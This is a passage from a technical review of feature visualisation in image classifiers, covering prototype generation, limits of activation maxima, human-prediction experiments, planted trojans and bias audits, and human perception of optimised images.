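| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
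| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

So the prototypes were slightly closer to the class average than ordinary members of the class. When Tagade and Rumbelow measured the size of the differences in activity instead of the rankings, prototypes were closer to the average than photographs in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers. They also used Olah and colleagues' method to make one image each for mosquito net, Alaskan malamute and flute. These scored 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31, lower than a typical photograph of the wrong class, while the prototypes of the same classes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54.

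This is good evidence that unnatural activity comes partly from the method of optimisation. The comparison with photographs is weaker evidence than it seems, because Geirhos and colleagues compared images in pairs, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with an average. A photograph's background, lighting and layout move it away from the average. A prototype without these details could be closer to the average than any photograph without being a better example of the class. Choosing the settings by path similarity also favours a high result on that measure, although the test classes did not include goldfish.

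The table also shows that the measure differs only slightly between a photograph of the wrong class and one of the right class, by 0.09 for ResNet-18. Much of the activity in a network is apparently common to all photographs, so a normalised value of 0 doesn't mean that two images have nothing in common.

Prototypes, like VITAL's images, may be central members of their class without being strong stimuli. Tagade and Rumbelow do not compare the prototypes' logits with those of photographs.

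### Gowns and mortarboards

If prototypes show what a network has learned, they should help people predict its mistakes. Tagade and Rumbelow tested this on two ImageNet classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard", the flat square cap that graduates wear. ResNet-18's gown prototype prominently showed a face with light skin, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns better on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 50 of darker-skinned people from the internet. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people, and the average probabilities for "academic gown" were 0.62 and 0.54 respectively.

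With 50 photographs in each group, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points. The gap of 12.5 points is only 1.3 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least that size in one direction or the other nearly one time in five. The result is compatible with the predicted bias and also with no bias. A gap of this size would need more than 110 photographs per group to reach two standard errors. There is also something wrong with the reported numbers, because 72.5% of 50 photographs is 36.25. Groups of 40 would fit both percentages, with 29 and 24 correct answers, but the standard error would then be about 10 points.

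The second prediction was better supported. The mortarboard prototype showed a much weaker face than the gown prototype, so Tagade and Rumbelow expected the network to mistake a mortarboard for a gown when a face was visible. They tested this on photographs of mortarboards without gowns. Accuracy was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. They don't give the number of photographs, but with 40 to 50 in each group the gap in accuracy would be between two and a half and three standard errors. The rise in the gown probability also matches the error they predicted. However, a cap on someone's head may be smaller or at a different angle than a cap on its own, and the test did not control for that.

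Tagade and Rumbelow emphasise that the prototypes suggested these hypotheses without any photographs. Interpreting a finished prototype requires no photographs, but they had used goldfish photographs to tune the method. They also checked the ImageNet training set and found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in the gown photographs, so someone browsing them might have made the same prediction. The tests show that a prototype can suggest a useful hypothesis. Testing whether prototypes do so reliably would require many classes, with the predictions written down in advance, or networks with known planted faults.

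Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their method does not address fooling circuits. Even if a prototype produces natural activity in most layers, a classifier like E, which receives the image itself, might still classify it as artificial.

### What a maximum cannot determine

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a reliable picture of how a network handles ordinary inputs if it provides only the inputs with the highest and lowest scores. They imagine an ideal method that finds both inputs exactly and reports their scores, and a user who then tries to predict the score of some other input.

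Knowing only the two scores, the user can guess their midpoint for every input and be wrong by at most half the range. By the theorem, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee anything better. For every function, there is another of the same kind with the same two images and scores, and the user's prediction must be wrong by at least half the range on some input for one of them. This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained to fit a dataset, and even for linear functions of two or more variables.

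A two-feature example shows why. Let a be the amount of orange in a picture and b the amount of fur, each between 0 and 1, and consider two possible goldfish scores:

f(a, b) = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b)  
g(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b)

Both f and g have a maximum of 1 for something orange without fur and a minimum of 0 for something furry that isn't orange, so the maximising and minimising images are the same for both. But an orange cat scores 0.9 with f and 0.1 with g, so the user cannot tell from the images whether its score is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

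We can predict responses to other inputs from strong stimuli if we already know a lot about the function the network computes. If the function is linear in a single variable, its values at the two extremes determine it exactly. If it changes only slowly between similar inputs, inputs close to the maximum must also have high scores.

The result for linear functions depends on the limits of the pixel range, which force the maximum into a corner of the cube. If we instead limit the length of the change from a neutral centre, much as Erhan and colleagues limited the length of the image, the best image for f is mainly orange and only slightly less furry than the centre, while the best image for g is the opposite. The change is then proportional to the weights, so together with the two scores it determines a linear function completely. This would not fix the method for deep networks, because they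 aren't linear. But the choice of limit affects how much we can learn from a maximum.

The theorem is a worst-case result, which proves that every function has a misleading counterpart but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, but they don't say how often it does. Tagade and Rumbelow object that test sets have the same weakness, since two networks can agree on every test image and differ on the next one. That is correct, but a random test set at least allows an estimate of the error on similar photographs. A strong stimulus allows no comparable estimate, because it isn't a random sample of the inputs the network will receive.

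### Can people predict the response?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well optimised images help people predict the responses of internal channels of Inception-V1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. These reference images were either photographs or images optimised by Olah and colleagues' method. Participants then saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the high one.

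Ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time, more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. It fell to 65% and 73% when participants saw only one highly activating reference image. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't, and channels chosen for their clear optimised images were not significantly easier than random ones.

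It is appropriate to test participants on photographs because people want to understand the network's behaviour on them, even though this may seem to give reference photographs an unfair advantage. But a reference photograph can help someone choose correctly without showing what the channel responds to. If all the reference photographs show dogs on grass, a person can pick the new dog on grass without knowing whether the channel detects the dog or the grass.

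Optimisation is supposed to be good at separating what causes an activation from what usually accompanies the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered, about 16% of a picture of the usual size. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. A separate group of 50 participants saw each kind of reference image.

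| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone, partly blurred or mixed with optimised images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Simple rules that ignore the channel did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave the right answer 63% of the time, and so did choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. Results varied a lot between channels. One that apparently responded to yellow and black was easy, while another's reference images had no obvious common feature.

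These experiments concern internal channels. A class output is different because people know its name, so they can guess which of two photographs has the higher goldfish score without seeing reference images. The test with covered squares makes more sense for classes. Fel and colleagues used it and found that MACO images helped people but the older optimised images did not. They did not test photographs as reference images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also describes this test, reports that success depended on the network as well as the method.

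Photographs also help people more than optimised images do in networks other than Inception-V1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated Borowski and colleagues' task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and optimised images always helped less. Larger and newer networks were no easier to predict. Optimised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped significantly more than those from the ordinary version, but photographs still helped much more. Adversarial training therefore makes optimised images more informative as well as more recognisable. All these figures describe easy cases, because the two photographs people had to choose between came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range.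 Accuracy fell sharply when the two activations were closer together.

Geirhos and colleagues used some of these results to look for units whose optimised images are more trustworthy. They started ascents from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Among 84 units of Inception-V1, people did better on those whose gradient turned less at the beginning (rank correlation −0.36), which fits the idea that the assumption holds for linear functions. But a second measure, how far the whole ascent departed from a straight line, was unrelated to people's success, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

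Nguyen and colleagues found no link between an image's score and how recognisable it was. Bladon and Bent report something similar for TRIBE v2, a model of brain activity, where the run with the highest predicted response did not give the clearest face. They therefore recommend choosing by eye from several runs, although this favours images that match what people expect.

The usual advice, which Geirhos and colleagues share, is to show optimised images and photographs together. They suggest using optimised images to find hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of recent vision models, showed participants an optimised image, the most activating photographs and maps of where the feature appeared in them. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new picture or described the feature in words. This tests how well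 people understand a feature with all the available help, but not whether the optimised image contributed anything. Testing that would require a second group that saw only the photographs and maps. In the test with covered squares, the group that saw five photographs and four optimised images did no better than the group that saw only photographs.

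## Can strong stimuli expose learned biases and planted faults?

Someone who audits a classifier wants to find features that it relies on but shouldn't. A strong stimulus can suggest candidates, because it sometimes contains something that isn't part of the class. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Generate several exemplars of a class.
2. Look for an element that recurs in them but doesn't belong to the class.
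3. Form a hypothesis about ordinary images, for example that adding this element to a photograph raises the class's score.
4. Test the hypothesis on natural images with and without the element.

Tagade and Rumbelow took all four steps with the academic gown, but the best-known example stops at the third.

### Dumbbells with arms attached

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, started from noise and optimised images for "dumbbell". The resulting images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The post suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

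The image prior only required the statistics of natural images, such as similar neighbouring pixels, so the arms must have come from the network. It is less clear how arms affect the network's classification of photographs. The network might miss a dumbbell with no arm in the picture, or it might label an empty arm "dumbbell". It might also get both right, because the bar and discs already raise the score enough and an arm adds only a little. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms and of arms without dumbbells, and Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test.

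If an arm in that position usually holds a dumbbell, the arm is evidence of one, and relying on it improves accuracy on similar photographs. This reliance becomes a fault on pictures where the association doesn't hold, such as those in a shop's catalogue.

### A traffic light on a bee

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022), carried out the fourth step by pasting one natural image into another. They first optimised patches that make a ResNet50 classify photographs of one class as another. The method is similar to the one used for the toaster sticker, but the ascent changes the internal state of the image generator BigGAN instead of the pixels. The patches cover a sixteenth of the picture and must work on many photographs and in many positions.

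The patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, whereas a patch optimised pixel by pixel for the same purpose contained only fine patterns. The researchers guessed that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. To test this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network gave the original picture a 55% probability of "bee" and the new one a 97% probability of "fly". The test matters because an optimised patch can also contain hidden patterns, and the patch alone doesn't show whether these or the visible circles change the label.

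For each association, Casper and colleagues show only the 6 photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object most raised the target class's score, and for most associations they tried up to ten different objects. These examples prove that the false associations exist, but not that they are common. Pasting in unrelated objects of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the bee.

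Ordinary class exemplars showed little sign of these associations. In an appendix, *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* reports that images optimised for the "fly" output alone contained limited evidence of anything like a traffic light. Pasting a blue object into a picture of an Indian elephant could make the network classify it as an African elephant, but the exemplars for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". The proposed explanation is that an exemplar shows what is typical of flies, whereas a patch shows what has to be added to a picture of a bee for the network to classify it as a fly. The patch can raise the probability of "fly" partly by lowering the bee logit.

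The appendix describes two simpler associations that the researchers note ordinary feature visualisation could have found without the patches. The network links "barbershop" to the stripes of a barber's pole, which is reasonable, and "bikini" to a particular type of skin, which is a harmful bias.

### Why plant a fault?

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary network, so when an audit finds nothing, either the method is poor or the network is sound. An audit can also produce a plausible but false hypothesis that passes for a success. Planting a fault solves both problems because the experimenters know what the audit should find.

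In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet50. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong class. To plant them, the team altered or relabelled a small share of the ImageNet training pictures, then trained the network on the full set for two more rounds. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

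| Type of trigger | Example | Pictures changed per trigger | How often the triggers work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted anywhere gives "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrawing a picture in the style of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork anywhere in a photograph gives "cicada" | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers each work on only one class of photograph. The strawberry trigger, for example, makes the network classify a red wolf as a goose but should not change how it classifies other pictures.

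As Casper and colleagues point out, the test also requires users to make predictions about features they have not seen the network handle. They applied nine tools to each fault and kept the ten best of 100 images from each tool. A separate group of 100 people saw each tool's images, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. For every fault, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table averages the results over the four triggers of each type.

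| Images shown | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class exemplars, frequency method | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Class exemplars, pattern network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Internal units, frequency method | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Internal units, pattern network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial patches made from pixels | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
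| Feature-level patches, optimised singly | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level patches, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine tools | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The frequency method comes from Olah and colleagues. The pattern network is a small network whose weights are adjusted by the ascent, and it computes the colour at each position. TABOR searches for small planted triggers, and SNAFUE uses optimised patches to select natural pictures that affect the network similarly.

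People did no better than chance with one kind of class exemplar and were right 37% of the time with the other, although both kinds maximise the same output of the same network. The image prior therefore largely determined whether people could see a planted fault. With the pattern network, 97% of participants identified the smiley and 83% the fork, but only 1% identified the strawberry. Guessing would have given about 12%, so the images must have led most people to a wrong option. The exemplars for "goose" may not have shown the strawberry because it isn't supposed to raise the goose score without a wolf. But the green star trigger also needs a particular object, since it works only on wallets, and 73% of participants identified it.

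The natural objects were the least reliable triggers, but with several tools they were the easiest to identify. BigGAN was trained on photographs, so it may generate a fork more easily than a star. The survey may also have made natural objects easier to identify, because their answer options were words while those for patches and styles were pictures.

Style triggers almost always worked, but no tool reliably revealed them. The best single result was 45%, for TABOR on a jellybean style, perhaps only because TABOR's images happened to look more like jellybeans than like the other options. Most of the tools search for a local patch or a distinct object rather than a style.

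The ranking of the tools is uncertain because results varied widely between triggers. If we treat the 12 triggers as a sample of all possible ones, the best single tool's average of 47% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Casper and colleagues caution that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same network. Entrants first had to beat the 49% success rate that people had achieved with all nine tools, in a survey with 100 evaluators and eight options per trigger. A team led by Yun set a new record with a retrained BigGAN that produces feature-level patches. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks Moore and others second, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation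 fourth. Style triggers remained very hard to identify.

The organisers had also planted four secret triggers, all natural objects. Entrants had one guess for each and no list of options, which is closer to a real audit.

| Trigger and resulting label | Yun and others | Nicolson | Moore and others | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon, "lawn mower" | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
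| Carrot, "drum" | correct | correct | basket | correct | barrel |
| Chair, "coho salmon" | correct | correct | correct | correct | white dog |
| Potted plant, "punching bag" | correct | correct | correct | Christmas tree | boxing gloves |

Some of the wrong guesses make sense. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear next to a punching bag. The network may well have learned these associations from ordinary photographs. If so, the guesses correctly described something it had learned, but not the feature they were meant to identify.

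A class with many natural features can hide a planted one in the same way. Suppose an optimised picture has room for one object, and a salmon adds 10 to the "coho salmon" logit while a chair adds 8. Ascent then produces a salmon, even if a chair alone would produce the label. More images may not help, because they may show a salmon's head, its scales or a river before they show a chair. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the logit tended to obscure planted features in favour of stronger natural ones. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and added a diversity term, but some of the problem remained.

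One solution is to subtract a clean network's response. If a salmon adds 10 to the salmon logit in both networks, while a chair adds 8 in the altered network and nothing in the clean one, the differences are 0 for the salmon and 8 for the chair. Nicolson ranked concepts by a difference of this kind. Yun's team compared the altered network's confusions with those of a clean one, and penalised patches that resembled the target class. Moore's team used a similar penalty.

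Subtraction is less suitable for exposing learned biases. Two networks trained on the same photographs have probably both learned to associate dumbbells with arms, so the arms would cancel out.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, found all four secret triggers without optimising an image. It translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's internal activity, then uses the gradient to measure how much a small step in that direction raises the class score. It can test any word quickly, but a person or a language model has to propose the word first.

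All the entrants knew that the network contained planted faults. An auditor usually doesn't know whether a network has any, and auditing a clean one can produce a false alarm, because adversarial patches such as the toaster sticker work even on networks without planted faults. *DISTIL* (2025) describes this as a common failure of methods that reconstruct triggers, since searching over individual pixels often leads to adversarial noise. It searches with a diffusion model instead. An attacker could also hide a trigger, much as Bareeva and colleagues hid a rifle detector behind a picture of a penguin.

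### Searching photographs instead

An auditor with a collection of photographs can look at the ones that score highest for a class. For "dumbbell", these photographs might also show arms, along with benches and gym floors that may not affect the score. But the photographs are real inputs, so a surprising label is already a confirmed error.

Whether search or ascent takes less computation depends on how many classes the auditor wants to check. Running ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through the network once ranks them for all 1,000 classes. An ascent of 2,560 steps needs 2,560 forward and backward passes for one class, or 2.56 million of each for all 1,000. Ascent therefore takes less computation for one class, while search takes less for all of them if the photographs have already been collected.

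Searching a collection of images can't reveal a feature that none of them contains. Casper and colleagues give this as the main argument for generating images, and it clearly applies to a smiley pasted onto a photograph. The argument is weaker for natural objects. If forks are as common in the validation photographs as in the relabelled training pictures, about 33 of the 50,000 contain one, and the network labels about ten of these "cicada". The validation set has only 50 real cicadas, so anyone who looked through the pictures labelled "cicada" would probably notice the forks. None of the nine tools was a plain search of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether generated images would have done better than one.

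Finding the right photographs doesn't always reveal which part of them matters. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that contributed to a decision, on pictures that contained the patch triggers. Most struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures the change in the output, consistently did better.

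SNAFUE combines the two approaches. It optimises ten patches for a target class, then searches 265,457 natural pictures for the 300 that produce activity late in the network most similar to that produced by the patches. It excludes any picture for which the network's ten most likely labels include the target class. It then pastes the 300 into photographs of another class and keeps the ten that most raise the target class's score.

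Casper and colleagues ran this search on a ResNet18 for 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Of the 50,000 pictures it selected, 6.9% produced the target label at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of real pieces of the target class screened in the same way. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic, only one picture in 1,000 produced the target label that often.

Some of the results look like biases learned from the training photographs. Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make the network label it a "carton", and adding a young child to one of a tandem bicycle could make it a "tricycle". Nobody had planted these associations, and the test used natural images. A search of whole photographs could have missed these associations unless it included, for example, a picture of a cat with an envelope.

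### Audits since 2025

*DEXTER*, which optimises a text prompt for a diffusion model, automates the first three steps of the procedure. Another model then looks for common elements in the pictures and writes a report on possible biases. Like ProDG, DEXTER does not need any of the classifier's training photographs.

Several of the tests in *DEXTER* use datasets with known biases. In Waterbirds, the species of a bird correlates with whether the background is land or water, so a correct report should mention the background. *DEXTER* reports better results than existing methods at describing the biases of a class. But the water in a picture may come from the diffusion model, so the fourth step is still necessary.

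*DEXTER* also includes a study in which 100 people compared its images with heat maps of the areas a classifier responds to. They found more similarities in meaning and context than for images from an earlier diffusion method, but fewer in shape, texture and colour. This is weaker evidence than recovering a known bias, because heat maps can be wrong, as the test of 16 attribution tools showed.

Auditors of medical networks have good reason to expect such faults. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reviews diagnostic networks that relied on the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, a surgeon's marks on the skin, or a chest drain. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so a network that relies on them may recognise only patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

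*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) uses activation maximisation to look for biases in everyday pictures and chest X-rays. It notes that common sense and familiarity with the subject help to distinguish the class from things that merely appear with it. Anyone can see that an arm isn't part of a dumbbell, but it may take a radiologist to notice that a feature in an optimised X-ray isn't part of the disease.

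Some medical biases may be invisible even to a radiologist. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* describes networks that can predict a patient's race from scans in which experts see no sign of it, and Alzheimer's classifiers that use cues to sex and race that people can't interpret. A strong stimulus could contain such a cue without anyone noticing, and a smoothness penalty might remove it.

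Two audits start from real images instead. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a network's internal activity into separate concepts and uses gradients on held-out images to find the ones that act as biases. It checks the results against known biases, then suppresses the suspect concepts to see whether the network's answers improve. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for misleading features that recur in particular parts of the image, and tests them by masking those parts. The same test would work for the dumbbells, by covering the arm in a photograph and measuring how far the dumbbell logit falls.

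## Do people and visual neurons respond to a network's strong stimuli?

An auditor can use a strong stimulus only if a person recognises something in it. Several experiments have tested whether people see the class in images optimised for a network, and others have recorded how neurons in monkeys' brains respond to optimised images. The results depend heavily on which network the images come from and which answers people are allowed to give.

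### Guessing the machine's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) describes eight online experiments, with 1,800 recruits, that tested whether people can work out how a network labels images made to fool it. In seven of them, participants learned that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and had to guess those answers.

The first experiment used 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. For each pattern, 200 people chose between the label AlexNet gave it and a label from one of the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who knew the answer for about half the images and guessed the rest would get the same score.

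| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 evolved patterns | The network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| 48 evolved patterns | The network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| 48 evolved patterns | The network's label, from 48 | 88% | 79% |
| 48 evolved patterns | "What is this?", from 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| 8 images like television static | Which image fits a label | 81% | 100% |
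| 100 altered handwritten digits | Which digit the network reported | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with a small noisy patch | The network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 objects with a misleading texture | The network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

People might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. The second experiment addressed this by using the network's second choice as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement with the network fell but did not disappear.

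The table's percentages make the agreement look stronger than it was. With 48 labels, a random guess matches the network's label 2% of the time, so an image can count as above chance even if only 6% of people chose that label. A more informative result is that the network's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance.

The static images are the most surprising case, because Nguyen and colleagues had called such images unrecognisable. For six of the eight labels, people chose the right image more often than any other. Zhou and Firestone note that a small object, often near the centre, is visible on very close inspection. People also improved from trial to trial, perhaps partly by ruling out images they had already chosen, since all eight images stayed on the screen and each label appeared only once.

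Participants could not answer "none of these" in any of the tasks. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Participants had no way to report this difference, and an ordinary classifier's output can't represent it either. The experiments therefore show that fooling images contain some features people associate with the class, but not that people see the images as examples of it.

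### When two networks disagree

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) asked people to judge controversial stimuli, which are images optimised so that two networks confidently give them different labels. People could also reject every class. Since they can't agree with both networks, every such image is evidence against at least one of them as a model of human vision. Unlike an adversarial example, a controversial stimulus doesn't require researchers to know the correct label in advance.

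Golan and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate probability for each class, so that a network could report several classes or none. To make network A report class a and network B report class b, they maximised

min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

If A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1, while B gives "3" 0.8 and "7" 0.3, the four terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is the smallest term, 0.7, so the ascent can reach a high score only by making all four terms high. Golan and colleagues started from random noise, used no image prior and kept images that scored at least 0.75.

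They compared nine classifiers of MNIST digits. When both networks in a pair had learned only to tell the digits apart, the images usually looked meaningless. This was true even for a network trained partly on pictures of things other than digits. When one of the pair was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and usually the one the generative model classified it as.

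Thirty people then rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, giving each of the ten digits a probability from 0% to 100%. A generative model called Analysis by Synthesis predicted their ratings best. A second experiment compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Sixty people took part in two groups, each of which rated 420 controversial images and 60 photographs. JEM, the network trained both to classify images and to give real ones low energy, predicted the ratings best, followed by two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial images alone, JEM and the adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly.

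No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. The ranking was different for ordinary images, where the networks trained only to classify did better than Analysis by Synthesis on digits, and an ordinary network first trained on ImageNet did best on CIFAR-10 photographs. Agreement with people on photographs is therefore a poor guide to agreement on optimised images.

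Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may also involve working out what each class would look like. Their results fit this idea, but the adversarially trained networks did nearly as well without learning to model images explicitly.

### Changing what people see

Researchers can also use robust networks to find changes to a photograph that make people see something else. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used four versions of ResNet50, one ordinary and three robust, to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. They showed the images to 119 online participants, who saw each one for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels.

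Gaziv and colleagues limited the length of the change, mostly to 30 or less. The greatest possible distance between two images of this size is 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of length 30 alters each pixel value by about 0.08 on average. They estimate that random changes up to this length don't affect what people recognise.

People chose the intended new animal 60% of the time after a change of length 30 made using a robust network, compared with 11% by guessing. Changes made using the ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the new animal up to the same distance. People could not answer "none of these" here either, but the same was true for the comparison images.

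The method also worked from other starting points. People chose the intended animal 55% of the time when the starting image was an arbitrary picture from the internet, and 70% when it was random noise. However, the images made from noise often looked unconvincing for some animals.

Another test used the robust network only to move the image away from its original class. About 90% of people's answers then differed from the original animal. This result is ambiguous on its own, because someone who recognised nothing and guessed among nine labels would also give a different answer 89% of the time. The 60% figure is better evidence that people saw a particular animal.

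It typically took about twice as large a change to disrupt people as to disrupt a separately trained robust network by the same amount. Among the robust networks, the one trained against changes of length 3 shifted people's answers most efficiently. The network trained against changes of length 10 was slightly less efficient, and the one trained against changes of length 1 was much less efficient. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that gradients look most natural at moderate levels of robustness.

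Experiments like these need categories that people know, while ImageNet has 120 separate breeds of dog. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* combines the logits f_i of the fine classes into a score for a broad category c:

S_c = log Σ_{i in c} exp(f_i) − log Σ_{j not in c} exp(f_j)

This is the log odds that the image belongs to any class in c. Increasing it favours dogs in general, so no breed has to be chosen in advance. Like a class probability, it also rises when the scores of classes outside c fall.

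### Teaching with exaggerated images

Changing a photograph to raise a network's logit for the correct class can make it easier for people to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) showed 62 people animal photographs for 17 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among 16 labels. Accuracy was 75% for the original photographs and up to 84% for versions the researchers had altered using a robust network, within a distance of 20 from the originals. Three standard methods of improving photographs had no significant effect on accuracy, although they changed the pixels more.

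The same logit also predicted which unaltered photographs people would find difficult. The image from a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher logit than the image from a randomly chosen incorrect answer about 72% of the time.

Talbot and colleagues then used the method to teach beginners to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of bowel tissue. They maximised the logit of the correct class minus the average logit of the other classes, which favoured features that separate the classes. The changes to the images were largest in the first lessons and disappeared before the end of training. The lessons also began with photographs that the network scored as easy. Everyone took the final test on ordinary, randomly chosen images.

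| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (control) | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, with changes shrinking over time | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| Unaltered, the same selection in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Altered and from easy to hard | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both tasks. For moths, the full method raised the margin above chance from about 22 to 35 percentage points, an increase of 58%. The increase was 72% for skin lesions and 33% for bowel tissue. Training also took 20% to 23% less time. The experiments had 521 participants in total, with roughly 30 in most teaching groups.

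The altered images of one moth species enlarged the distinctive spots on its wings. This is like the exaggerated eggs and beaks in the animal experiments, except that participants later had to recognise the normal version. Because they did better on unaltered images, they must have learned something about the real classes from the exaggeration, or at least where to look.

However, selecting easy photographs helped about as much as altering them, and combining the two was not significantly more accurate than the better one alone. Learners may therefore gain as much from a high-scoring photograph as from an optimised one. When raising the logit involved large changes to the image, harmless moles also tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which shows how they differ from melanomas but hides how varied they are. Talbot and colleagues also warn that their skin images come mostly from people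 with pale skin, so exaggerating "melanoma" might teach beginners to recognise it only on pale skin.

### Do networks and people rank examples alike?

Another way to compare networks with people is by what they treat as typical of a category. In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) identified the most and least typical members of everyday categories for each of 42 ImageNet networks. They report that the results were similar across networks and largely agreed with human judgements.

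These "prototypes" are probably existing ImageNet classes or images that the researchers selected rather than synthesised. The code repository, iitis' *What is the doggest dog?* (2024), offers three strategies to "determine" a prototype within a category such as bird or fish, and its instructions do not mention generating images. One strategy depends on a random start, as gradient ascent often does, but its illustrations use multidimensional scaling, which maps existing items by similarity.

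In a related study, *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, Filus and Domańska (2025) compare classes in 42 networks without using images. They treat the weights leading to each class output as a template of the class and compare the templates. The results are mostly sensible, but some similarities may come from the classes' typical surroundings. For example, "scuba diver" was among the five classes closest to "tiger shark" in four of the five networks shown.

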